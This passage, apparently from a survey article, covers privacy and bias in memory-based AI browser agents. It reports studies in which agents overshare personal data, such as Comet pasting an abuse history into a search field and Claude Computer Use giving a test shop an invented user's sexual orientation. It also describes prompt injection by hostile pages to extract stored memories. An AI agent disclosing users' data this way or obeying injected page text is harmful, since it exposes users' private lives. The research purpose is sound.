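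Users can also delete only what they can find. With the chats gone and only the saved memories left, ChatGPT's memory page showed about 40% of the invented details, but ChatGPT revealed about 71% when asked directly. Gemini and Copilot showed no memories, yet both could answer questions about some of the details. Claude was the only assistant whose answers revealed no more than its memory page.

### When the product closes

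The closure of Atlas created a problem that neither deletion rule covers. OpenAI planned to announce the closure on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users until 9 August to save their bookmarks and anything else they wanted, and warned that the browser might not open after that.

But users viewed and deleted their browser memories in Atlas's own settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, a help page for former users, tells them not to assume that uninstalling the browser deletes its data. Changing ChatGPT's memory settings may not delete it either, and deleting ChatGPT conversations does not. People with questions or requests about the data have to use OpenAI's privacy portal or contact its support staff.

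The page gives no date by which OpenAI will delete the memories of users who don't request it. Someone who stopped using Atlas may therefore still have a description of their browsing attached to their account, with no ordinary way to view it. Automatic expiry, as Mozilla does it, would work better than deletion on request because it doesn't depend on the user remembering that the data exists.

### What ChatGPT remembers now

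OpenAI moved Atlas's browsing features into ChatGPT's desktop app, whose built-in browser it describes as separate from the user's Chrome profile. In 2026 it also introduced a new memory system, which OpenAI's *Dreaming* says is meant to keep memories current and correct over several years of use. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits users can't see all of the profile. The system can draw on past conversations, stored files and connected apps, so to remove a fact completely, a user must delete it from each of these as well as from the memories.

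A separate feature called Computer History records what users do in the apps and websites they select. IT Brief Australia reports that the feature keeps temporary files of these events on the user's Mac for up to 48 hours and saves the resulting memories there as plain-text files.

| Product | What it learns from | Raw record | Memories | If the user deletes the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox Smart Window | Browsing and chats | On the device; Mozilla processes a copy and says it keeps none | On the device; they expire unless later activity renews them | Memories stay |
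| ChatGPT Atlas (closed August 2026) | Pages visited | OpenAI deleted page content at once and summaries within 7 days | In the user's account, with no stated expiry | Associated memories went too, after a delay |
| ChatGPT memory | Chats, files, connected apps | In the user's account or the connected app | In the user's account; only partly visible | A saved memory may stay |
| ChatGPT Computer History | Selected apps and websites | On the Mac for up to 48 hours | On the Mac as plain text | Memory files stay until the user deletes them |

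Agents also create new history by acting. Cubbins (2026) reports in *Google is adding a dedicated Chrome history tab* that Google has been testing a tab in Chrome's history that lists what its Gemini assistant has done, such as downloading files and filling in passwords. Such a log would help users check on the agent, but it would also be another record to protect.

### An audit of browser extensions

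Outsiders can record what leaves a user's computer, though they can't see what a company deletes from its servers. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) recorded this traffic for nine AI assistants installed as Chrome extensions. They used a program placed between the browser and the internet to decrypt and save all the traffic. They visited 20 websites and used their own accounts to log in to ten of them, including a health portal, an email service and a bank. On each site they asked the assistant to summarise the page and answer a question about it.

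Eight of the nine extensions sent their requests to the developer's own server, and the ninth, ChatGPT for Google, sent them directly to ChatGPT. Many sent the content of private pages, including medical records from the health portal. Merlin also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on the IRS website. Harpa sent health and student records even though its developer claimed in the Chrome store that it didn't collect user data.

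Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and Perplexity's server then fetched the page. Since the server wasn't logged in as the user, it could retrieve only what anyone could see. This protects a medical record behind a login, but it wouldn't fully protect Robin, because the address of the clinic's page reveals its subject.

Some of the data went to other companies. Merlin sent users' questions word for word to Google Analytics, a service that measures how people use websites and apps. Sider and TinaMind sent identifiers for the user or the conversation to Google. Harpa and MaxAI sent the addresses of visited pages to Mixpanel, another analytics company.

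Storing history locally isn't enough to keep it private. For example, two of the assistants, Harpa and an extension called Copilot, stored the user's entire chat history in a database inside the browser but sent all of it to their servers with every new question.

None of the extensions appeared to track scrolling, clicking or moving between pages when the user wasn't using the assistant, but Sider and Copilot started automatically whenever the user ran a Google search.

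Vekaria and colleagues also tested whether the assistants built profiles. They invented a rich man from Southern California, born in the 1980s, who liked horse riding, and revealed these five traits in three ways. In the first, they typed statements such as "I was born on May 22nd, 1989" into Google, or into the assistant if the search didn't trigger it. In the second, they only visited ten web pages that hinted at the traits, and in the third, they also had the assistant summarise those pages. They then asked the assistant yes-or-no questions about each trait. The table counts the traits for which it answered "yes" in at least two of three attempts.

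| Assistant | Nothing revealed | Stated in searches or chat | Pages visited | Pages summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Monica | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| ChatGPT for Google | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Merlin | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MaxAI | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Harpa | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TinaMind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the apparent profiling here is an assistant repeating what the user told it. Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google and Copilot could still repeat it in a new tab, so they had evidently stored something. But after the researchers merely visited pages, only Merlin and MaxAI answered "yes" more often than they did with no information about the user. Sider and Monica gave two "yes" answers in both cases, presumably by guessing.

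The audit is strong evidence of what extensions send, but it only weakly supports the claim that they learned from browsing. The low scores for visited pages don't apply to Atlas or Firefox, whose developers built them to learn from the pages people visit. The audit covers extensions as they were by 2025, and their developers may have changed them since.

### Police, employers and thieves

In October 2025 Axios reported that investigators had requested a user's ChatGPT history in a warrant, which was obtained by Forbes and described as the first of its kind. The warrant concerned conversations, not browser memories, but a company that keeps memories in its users' accounts could presumably receive the same demand for them.

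Prosecutors in American states that restrict abortion have used searches like the ones in Cohen's test as evidence. A warrant only gets police the data a company still has. If police had asked OpenAI about an Atlas user a month after a clinic visit, the page content and the summary should have been gone, but a memory of the visit could have remained. If Mozilla deletes what it says it deletes, it would have no memories to hand over, and police would need the user's computer to get them.

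Keeping memories on the computer protects them from demands made to the company but not from people who can use the computer. A partner who knows Robin's password could open Firefox's settings and read the list. Plain-text memory files are even easier to read because they need no special software. A thief with an unlocked laptop could read a short summary of its owner's habits instead of working through thousands of visits.

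Malicious extensions can also take data from the browser. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) examines AI extensions that do this secretly. The audit by Vekaria and colleagues shows how much an ordinary extension can read once installed, and a malicious one can ask for the same permissions.

What an employer can see depends largely on whose computer and account the worker uses. OpenAI said that other members of a company's ChatGPT workspace couldn't see someone's Atlas memories unless that person shared their account or device. It also warned that an employer might see web activity even in Atlas's incognito mode. Robin looked at the job board on two Tuesday mornings, quite possibly at work. If Robin was using the office network, the employer may have been able to see the visits, whatever the browser did with its memories.

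Robin also has a legal claim to the data. Loomba and Leong, two privacy specialists at a law firm, explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026) that a saved memory usually sits in storage that the company can search, like a customer database, so the company can have a duty to let people access, correct and delete their data. California's privacy law expressly treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, and European law requires personal data to be accurate. Under either law, Robin would have good grounds to demand that a company correct "prefers vegan recipes".

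Information that a company has used to train a model is much harder to remove. Jarin and colleagues cite draft guidance in which Britain's data protection regulator acknowledges that a company may be unable to correct or erase such data without retraining or deleting the model.

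## How a personalised agent discloses personal information to others

A web agent can also give personal information to people who have no access to its memories. When Robin's agent books an appointment or buys a present, the website receives everything the agent types and clicks, and any advertising company whose code runs on the page may receive it too. Some disclosure is unavoidable, so not every disclosure should count as a violation of privacy. A clinic, for example, can't book in a patient without a name.

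### Which disclosures violate privacy

Many researchers who study agents rely on contextual integrity, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. Nissenbaum explains in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) that judging a flow requires five details.

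| Part | Meaning | Robin books with Dr Hale | The agent mentions Dr Hale to an insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whom the information is about | Robin | Robin |
| Sender | Who passes it on | Robin, through the agent | The agent, without asking Robin |
| Recipient | Who receives it | The clinic | An insurance site |
| Type of information | What it concerns | Health | Health |
| Transmission principle | The condition under which it flows | In confidence, for treatment | None that Robin agreed to |

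Suppose Robin asks the agent to buy travel insurance for a week in Spain, and the agent retrieves its memory about Dr Hale. If the form requires only dates, a destination and an age, mentioning the clinic visits would violate Robin's privacy, even though Robin willingly gave the clinic the same information.

The case changes if the insurer asks about recent medical treatment, as insurers commonly do. An honest answer fits the norms of buying insurance. A false answer can invalidate a policy, and an agent that kept all health information secret could leave Robin without cover. But the agent shouldn't answer from memory. Robin may prefer an insurer that doesn't ask, and an error in the agent's memory, such as a record that Robin has diabetes, could raise the price. The agent would do better to stop at the question and let Robin answer.

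This theory therefore distinguishes privacy from secrecy. Consent is one condition that can govern a flow of information, and others include a promise of confidentiality or a legal duty to report.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply to agents than to doctors because it starts from norms that people already share, and few such norms exist for what a shopping assistant with access to a year of someone's browsing history may tell a shop. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no older counterpart, and suggests judging them by the interests they affect, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

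It is appropriate for the baby shop to know that Robin bought a cot blanket, but the norms for a purchase may not cover a derived memory such as "is expecting a baby". Nissenbaum raises this question about inferred data in general. An agent that passed on the inference would disclose something Robin never told anyone, and in this case something false.

An agent overshares when it discloses personal information that the task doesn't need. It may do this in what it types or says, or its searches and clicks may reveal a preference that it never states. A hostile page may also induce it to disclose information it has retrieved.

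### Typing and clicking

*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents overshare on Amazon and eBay when nobody is attacking them. Three of the four authors worked at Brave, a browser company with its own agent, one of them as an intern. Brave summarises the results in *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*.

The researchers invented shoppers with ten attributes each and sorted the attributes by hand into those the task needed and those it didn't. A language model wrote each shopper's attributes into a chat transcript, a forwarded email or a plain request. One shopper needs cheap glucose test strips, and the chat transcript also mentions a divorce, a gym membership and a liking for Apple products. The researchers used 30 shoppers for each of the three prompt styles on each of two sites, giving 180 tasks. Two agent frameworks, Browser-Use and AutoGen,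 attempted every task with each of three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs.

Roh and colleagues divide oversharing into four categories, illustrated here with the divorce.

| | States the detail outright | Lets an observer infer it |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | Searches for test strips "for recently divorced women" | Searches for "blood glucose for single mom" |
| Clicking or scrolling | Clicks a "Recently Divorced" filter | Scrolls through party supplies for single mothers |

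On Amazon, Browser-Use with GPT-4o disclosed unneeded details outright 905 times through clicks and other navigation and 182 times through typing. The paper's main claim, that behaviour reveals five times as much as text, is based on these counts. However, most of the disclosures that an observer would have to infer were typed, with 325 made through text and 45 through behaviour. When both kinds are counted, behaviour accounts for a little under twice as many disclosures as text. On eBay, the same agent disclosed more outright by typing (58 times) than by clicking (28 times).

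The totals also probably overstate the problem. The shopper in the plain request says they really want test strips with Bluetooth, but the researchers marked this preference as unneeded. An agent that clicked on a Bluetooth product was therefore counted as oversharing, even though many shoppers would consider that good service. In the paper's comparison of search phrases, all three models were good at leaving out health information and mostly disclosed lifestyle preferences. The language model that counted the disclosures could also read the agent's notes to itself, which a website can't see.

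GPT-4o typed 325 inferable details on Amazon, compared with 12 for o3. Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o being the stronger model, but o3 completed more of the tasks with Browser-Use, 93% compared with GPT-4o's 74%. These results give little reason to expect more capable models to overshare more.

Removing the unneeded details beforehand didn't stop agents from finishing their tasks, and often helped. Browser-Use's success rate rose in five of the six combinations of site and prompt style, by up to 17.9 percentage points, and fell slightly in the sixth. Each combination had about 30 tasks, so the largest gain is about five tasks. The paper's text reports an overall rise from 73.4% to 99.4%, but the gains in its table average only about eight points. The success rates also rely on Browser-Use's own assessment of whether it completed each task.

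The researchers then manually tested three commercial agents with ten prompts. They found no oversharing by Brave's agent or ChatGPT Atlas. Perplexity's browser, Comet, pasted an entire forwarded email into the search box of *Psychology Today*'s website. The email included a history of childhood abuse, the person's medication and the name of their employer. Ten prompts are too few to rank the products, especially when one of the companies helped run the test, but Comet's disclosure is serious even if such cases are rare.

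In all of these tests, the personal details were in the prompt. A user who pastes in an email can reread it first, but Robin would normally not see which memories the agent had retrieved before it started typing.

### Forms that ask for too much

A website can also ask the agent for personal information. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, as part of a broader study of eight agents. They took 15 measurements and counted a concern only when an agent exposed its user to a risk that an ordinary browser would have prevented. They compared agents built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, with Chrome. They found 30 concerns in total and at least two in every agent.

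| What they tested | Concerns | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's components | 8 | Seven agents required a model on a company's server; one used an outdated browser |
| Protection from dangerous sites | 8 | Six gave no warning about a known phishing page |
| Tracking between sites | 3 | Two separated sites' stored data less strictly than Chrome; one kept data that users couldn't delete |
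| Privacy dialogs | 5 | Four accepted all cookies in at least one test; one always allowed notifications |
| Disclosure of personal data | 6 | Four agents gave personal data to a test site |

The total of 30 is not very informative because it counts a model on a remote server the same as disclosing a password. The separate results are more useful.

To test disclosure, the researchers invented a woman called Sarah and gave each agent her details through the channels it supported, such as an earlier chat, a connected email account or a browser profile. They then asked the agent to find the cheapest shoes on a test site. One version of a product page showed the price but offered a discount in return for personal information. Another hid the price until the visitor supplied that information.

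Claude Computer Use and an agent called Director disclosed Sarah's email address, postcode, login details, age, gender, sexual orientation and race in both versions. Director also disclosed her credit card number. Claude for Chrome disclosed only her age and postcode, and only when the page hid the price. In one run, ChatGPT Agent worked out the user's postcode from its IP address and disclosed it. The agents that disclosed nothing mostly entered made-up values, such as "test@example.com", or reported that they couldn't find the price.

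Claude Computer Use, Claude for Chrome and Director disclosed information from an earlier chat or message. This source is closer to a stored memory than the prompts in the shopping tests were, though it still isn't browsing history. An agent that tells a shoe shop its user's sexual orientation to get a discount can't be relied on to leave the optional "reason for visit" box on the clinic's form empty.

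### Assistants with stored memories

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with a large store of memories about a person can withhold them when writing to other people. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each and gave the model all of a person's details at once. The model then wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord or applying for a loan.

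GPT-5 labelled each detail as necessary or inappropriate for each task, once as someone strict about privacy, once as someone pragmatic and once as someone unconcerned. The researchers scored only the cases where all three labels agreed. The model attempted each task five times, and a detail counted as a violation if the model revealed it in even one attempt at a task where it was inappropriate.

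| Model | Details revealed inappropriately at least once | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

One message told a landlord about the writer's suspended nursing licence. Models often chose the right subject but shared too much detail about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial details it needed, but also 14.3% of the financial details it shouldn't have received. An equivalent for Robin would be telling an insurer the dates of every appointment when it asked only about current medication.

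These percentages don't mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages contained a violation. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had revealed only 0.1% of the details inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40. If a model has probability p of disclosing a particular detail each time, and each occasion is independent, the probability of at least one disclosure in n occasions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose Robin's agent has a 1% chance of mentioning Dr Hale in any task where it shouldn't. Over 100 such tasks, the chance that it mentions her at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A rate that looks good in a single test can therefore be too high for an agent that someone uses every day.

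*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of the benchmark's memories make sense only alongside others, and that much of the published data has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The models are also well behind the best available at the end of 2026.

Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyBench*, tested assistants that retrieve only some of the stored material, as PACMEM does. They invented 48 people and nearly 32,000 documents, including messages, blog posts, conversations with AI assistants and purchase histories. Some documents contained secrets, each with a list of people allowed to know it. An assistant replied to messages in the user's name, while another model played an acquaintance who tried to learn a secret in up to ten rounds of conversation.

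The assistants, running on five different models, revealed the whole secret in 15.8% of conversations with people who weren't supposed to know it. Asking outright worked only slightly better than steering the conversation towards a related subject (16.3% against 15.3%). These figures exclude partial hints, so the overall rate of disclosure was probably higher. The rate may be lower with an ordinary clinic's form, which doesn't keep pressing for an answer.

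The retrieval step was much worse at protecting secrets than the models were. In about 63% of the turns with someone who wasn't entitled to a secret, it fetched a document containing one. This is unsurprising, since similarity search doesn't account for who is asking. Robin's request for travel insurance could similarly bring up Dr Hale, because insurance and clinics both relate to health.

In a simulated workplace, Fu, Qin and colleagues, in *CI-Work*, found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9% for agents that retrieve internal information.

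None of the studies of disclosure gave an agent a real person's browsing history.

| Study | Personal data | Browsing history | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roh and colleagues | Invented shoppers, described in the prompt | None | Shopped on Amazon and eBay |
| Ukani and colleagues | An invented person's details, in chats, emails and browser profiles | None | Visited test sites |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Ten invented people's memories | None | Wrote messages |
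| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | 48 invented people's documents | Invented purchases only | Replied to messages |

Their percentages therefore can't predict how often Robin's agent would mention Dr Hale. But the underlying weakness probably applies to it too, because memories from browsing reach the model as text, just as memories from chats do.

### What trackers and networks can observe

An agent's clicks can reveal personal information even if it types none. An advertising company that recognises the same browser on a clinic's site and a job board can connect the two visits. Modern browsers hinder this by giving the company separate storage on each site. Ukani and colleagues found that Amazon's Nova Act and Browser Use separated this storage less thoroughly than Chrome. Director kept data between sessions without telling users or letting them delete it.

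Comet did better than an ordinary Chrome installation because it blocked all the analytics code in the test. Agents that accept every cookie may expose their users to more tracking, and it is unclear whether those users have consented.

Personalisation gives trackers more to learn from, because the agent's clicks reflect its memories. If Robin's agent visits a new recipe site and ticks "vegan", the site and its trackers receive a conclusion that the agent drew from browsing elsewhere, and they cannot tell that it is wrong.

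An internet provider or an employer's network can often see the names of the sites a computer visits, though it can't normally read the pages. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* examines what these names reveal about the users of research agents, which answer a question by reading many sources. Such an agent may visit 70 to 140 domains in a short time. The number is partly a result of the test, because the researchers told agents to open at least five pages and rewrote questions that were too vague.

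The researchers gave a language model the list of domains from one run, along with five examples of other questions and the domains they had led to, and asked it to reconstruct the question. GPT-4 graded the results from 0 to 1. For the agent GPT Researcher, the reconstructions scored 0.77 for the user's goal, 0.74 for the kind of source and 0.52 for the exact subject. These are similarity scores on 20 questions, not the share of questions recovered, although the abstract describes the result as recovering "over 73%" of the functional and domain knowledge in the prompts. A separate rating of overall similarity was only 0.42.

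In a second test, the researchers invented people with 32 traits each and had an agent answer their questions over seven sessions. From only the domains the agent visited, a model typically inferred 12 to 14 traits with a score above 0.7. Health insurance scored 0.98 and veteran status 0.90. If the invented people resembled the American population, most would have insurance and few would be veterans, so guessing without the domains would probably also score well. The score for religion, 0.73 to 0.77, is more worrying because religion is sensitive and harder to guess.

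Visiting fewer sites would reduce disclosure. Cutting the number of domains to a tenth lowered the score for the user's goal from 0.77 to 0.61 and hardly affected the rated quality of the agent's reports. Adding five decoy questions lowered the score to 0.57, but decoys use extra time and bandwidth.

A user can also hide the domains from the local network with a virtual private network (VPN), though the VPN's operator may then be able to see them. An agent whose browser runs on its maker's servers, such as ChatGPT Agent, also keeps the domains off the office network. Robin's employer would then see a connection to OpenAI instead of one to a job board, while OpenAI would handle the browsing.

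### Hostile pages

The model receives the user's request, the retrieved memories and the words on the current page as one long text, and has to determine which parts to follow. Developers can mark the page as untrusted, but the model may still follow instructions in it. Someone who controls part of a page can therefore write text that the model treats as an instruction from the user, which is called prompt injection. Ukani and colleagues didn't test prompt injection, but they describe earlier work in which researchers used it to obtain files from a Comet user's computer.

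Prompt injection also weakens the separation between sites. A browser normally prevents code on a recipe site from reading Robin's page at the clinic, even when both are open. But an agent may read the clinic's page, keep its contents in the model's input and then type on the recipe site. If a hostile recipe site's injected instructions got the agent to type the clinic's information there, the site could obtain it without defeating the browser's protection.

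Stored history increases how much personal information a hostile page could obtain from Robin's agent. Without it, the page could obtain only what the agent had seen during the task or could open through Robin's accounts. A personalised agent may also have details from months of unrelated browsing, already condensed into statements such as "is looking for part-time bookkeeping work".

How much personal information is at risk probably also depends on which of Kim and colleagues' two access schemes the agent uses. With pre-execution access, a hostile page can obtain only the memories the agent retrieved at the start. With on-demand access, the agent starts with fewer memories, but a hostile page might get it to look up more.

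Agents may also fail to recognise pages that a browser would flag. Six of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues tested opened a harmless test page from Google's list of dangerous sites without showing a warning. If a fake version of the clinic's site asked Robin to log in, Robin might enter the password, assuming that the agent had checked the site.

### How well the defences work

The simplest defence is to tell the model to protect the user's privacy. When Roh and colleagues did this with 13 invented shoppers, the oversharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suspect that mentioning irrelevant information drew the model's attention to it. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test, a similar instruction reduced the share of conversations that disclosed secrets from 15.8% to 5.1%, although one model, Kimi-K2, revealed more when asked directly. In Mireshghallah and colleagues' test, instructions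 made GPT-5 disclose fewer inappropriate details but also omit more necessary ones.

The difference may arise because a secret with a list of permitted listeners is easier to protect than many small details whose relevance depends on the task. Even where the instruction worked, the retrieval step still fetched secret documents about as often as before, so a single mistake by the model could reveal them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues recommend controlling access before the documents reach the model. Removing unneeded details before the agent starts follows the same principle.

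Training can also reduce inappropriate disclosure. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept a small model's violations below 5% after 48 tasks in the CIMemories benchmark, compared with about 26% before training. But training for other purposes can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model trained to be more helpful could start volunteering irrelevant private memories, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

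Some commercial agents have safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement, or hand the decision back to the user. A critical alert stopped Claude Computer Use from entering Sarah's credit card number, though the agent had already disclosed her other details. Google's Project Mariner asked the user what to do about cookie banners and some permission requests. Asking the user is also a sensible response to the insurer's medical question, but an agent that asked about every box on a form would save Robin little work.

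Ukani and colleagues reported 13 problems to the agents' makers in October and November 2025. Perplexity fixed Comet's missing warnings about dangerous sites, Amazon paid a reward, and Google gave the report it received the second-highest priority. OpenAI dismissed the report about ChatGPT Agent's missing warnings. Three of the reports concerned the disclosure of personal data. Director's maker dismissed one, and Anthropic asked for more information about the other two. By publication, neither company had announced a fix.

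## How personalisation turns behaviour into stereotypes

A personalised agent can treat Robin unfairly without disclosing anything. Suppose it reads the search for iftar dishes in Robin's log and concludes that Robin is Muslim. When Robin asks for a restaurant to take a client to, the agent leaves out every place that serves wine, and Robin probably never finds out why the list is shorter.

This is stereotyped personalisation, treating a user based on an assumption about a group they seem to belong to rather than on their own preferences. The table distinguishes it from two other things an agent might do with the same entries.

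| Entry in the log | Using Robin's own behaviour | Inferring a group | Acting on an assumption about the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for iftar dishes | Finds the same recipes again on request | Robin is Muslim | Leaves out restaurants that serve wine |
| Cot blanket | Suggests the same shop for another present | Robin is expecting a baby | Shows only jobs that allow home working |
| Glucose test strips | Reorders the same brand | Robin has diabetes | Removes desserts from a recipe search |

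An agent can use Robin's behaviour without guessing what kind of person Robin is. To reorder the test strips, it only needs the brand Robin bought.

### When the guess about the group is right

All three guesses about Robin are wrong, but more accurate guesses wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose 60% of expectant parents want to work from home, compared with 30% of other job seekers (both figures are invented). An agent that showed only home-working jobs to every expectant parent would suit most of them. It would also hide every office job from the other 40%, who would lose options because of what other expectant parents want. They never asked for this and can't see which jobs are missing from the list.

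A person's own record is usually better evidence than the group average. Suppose 60% of expectant parents want to work from home, compared with 30% of everyone else. Suppose also that people who are happy to work in an office save adverts for office jobs four times as often as people who want to work from home. Each saved advert then divides the odds that someone wants home working by four. After three saved adverts, the probability is about 2% for an expectant parent and under 1% for anyone else, so the gap between the groups has shrunk from 30 percentage points to less than two.

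A long browsing history could make an agent rely less on stereotypes, provided the model gives the person's own choices proper weight. This is the best argument for personalising from behaviour instead of a demographic profile.

A correct guess about someone can harm them when the model knows little else about them. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked models for advice on negotiating a job offer on behalf of men and women with identical qualifications. In their main experiment, they sent 80,000 queries to four models and indicated gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

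The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. The odds that a model gave remote or hybrid work a higher priority were 2.32 times as high for women as for men. The odds were 1.48 times as high for reduced hours or part-time work, and 0.61 times as high for company shares. These differences closely followed the views of 500 American adults about which terms suit a caregiver and which suit a breadwinner, although the queries didn't mention children or family.

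Robin does want part-time work, and an agent should use that preference. An agent that recommended part-time work to every woman would sometimes be right, but only by luck. The experiment tested chat advice without stored memory, so it doesn't show what a model would do with a record like Robin's.

### Where bias enters

A browsing history can be biased before any model reads it. It records what someone did, which depends partly on what they could afford, whom they were shopping for and what websites showed them. Users may also bring their own prejudices. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) examines this by having a model rewrite exam questions as messages from users who hold stereotyped views of some group.

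A model can introduce more bias when it summarises the history. For example, a model wrote the customer profiles in PersonalWAB, by Cai and colleagues. A reader could easily mistake "female, 30s, teacher" in such a profile for something the customer had said, when the model had only guessed it from purchases.

Models may base guesses about users on stereotypes that don't match what people buy. In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) gave five models the real Amazon purchases of 3,449 Americans who didn't share their accounts, and asked for each buyer's gender. The models did moderately well, but all five associated vehicle lift kits and DVD players with men, even though women bought them more often in this data. An ordinary statistical model trained on the same purchases would have associated these products with women.

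Retrieval can worsen stereotyping by selecting the entries that reveal most about a user's identity. The best evidence comes from *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), which is also the study closest to a personalised shopping agent. The researchers gave 13 models access to an invented user's profile or emails and asked them to recommend five flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes from a fixed list of 200. Requests such as "I have a meeting in Chicago" gave no hint of the user's wealth. The 32 users were all called Alex and covered every combination of five traits, each with two possible values: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood.

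The researchers then calculated the gap

Δ = E[p | wealthy] − E[p | in financial trouble],

where p is the average price of the recommended options and E is the average over all users of that kind. The table gives the gap for five of the models when they could consult the whole profile.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
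| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

When Claude Opus 4.8 worked from emails instead, the gap for flights was $248 if it could open only two emails and $59 if it could open the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and in 97% of its two-email runs it opened the two emails about money. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the rest of the inbox dilutes the information in those two emails. PACMEM gives the model at most seven memories, so it might concentrate information about a user's identity in a similar way.

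Finally, bias can enter when the agent chooses search terms, filters or products. GPT-5-nano found the financial information but made little use of it when choosing flights, so a model doesn't necessarily act on what it finds about a user's wealth. A stereotyped search term probably does more damage than a stereotyped choice of product, because it affects everything the agent retrieves afterwards. If the agent turns "dinner recipe" into "halal dinner recipe", Robin can't correct the error by choosing a different result.

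A price gap isn't necessarily unfair, since a wealthy traveller may well want a better seat. When users asked for the cheapest flight, which is the fairest test, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the paper's most alarming finding, that agents put inferred wealth ahead of an explicit instruction, comes largely from one fairly old model.

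### Invented users with stereotyped interests

The benchmarks for personalised web agents don't test for stereotyping, and their simulated users may hide it. In PersonalWAB the purchases are real, but a model writes the instructions, matching their length, tone and level of detail to the user's profile. The agent may therefore be responding to a model's idea of how someone with that profile, such as a woman in her sixties, would ask for a product.

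Persona2Web goes further. Kim and colleagues start from a user's demographic data, Dem(u), and a set D of 21 areas of interest, such as shopping or travel. GPT-4o, written here as M, then selects K areas and gives a reason ρ for each:

{(d₁, ρ₁), …, (d_K, ρ_K)} = M(Dem(u), D)

GPT-4o also uses the demographic data to write the user's preferences within each area and the events of their year. The invented user's tastes therefore reflect what GPT-4o associates with that age, gender and background. Kim and colleagues distribute the demographic traits evenly across users, which ensures that every group appears but does not stop GPT-4o from giving each group stereotyped interests.

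The same objection applies to PersonaTrail. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on language models may introduce demographic bias, but say that randomly sampling varied profiles from a collection called PersonaHub "effectively mitigates such risks". After the sampling, however, a model assigns each profile four to eight kinds of website and picks the site that fits the profile best.

Random sampling determines who is in the benchmark, but the bias would come from what the model assigns to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives car-repair sites to 70% of the men and 5% of the women, when the true figures are 30% and 15%. Sampling 200,000 profiles instead of 200 would still give about 70% and 5%. The paper's main text doesn't report a measurement of demographic bias that would show whether this happened.

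An agent that relied on stereotypes could do better on simulated users than on real people. If a model used gender and age to write a user's browsing record, a guess based on those traits is more likely to be right when the record is ambiguous. The agent couldn't succeed by stereotyping alone, though, since agents without any history almost always failed on both benchmarks.

### What researchers have measured in chatbots

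Three studies of chatbots measured stereotyping directly. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven models about 120,000 artificial requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race, some stated it ("keep in mind, I am Black"), and others only hinted at it, through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, such as an organisation the user volunteered for. The researchers then used official statistics to calculate the share of people in each recommended place who were of the user's race.

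Afterwards they asked the model whether race had influenced its recommendations. The table shows GPT-4o's results for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Each percentage is the average share of residents who were of the user's race.

| User's race | No sign of race | Model answered that race played no part | Model answered that race played a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 10.6% | 11.9% | 18.5% |
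| Black | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Hispanic | 35.2% | 38.3% | 49.0% |
| White | 39.2% | 39.3% | Never gave this answer |

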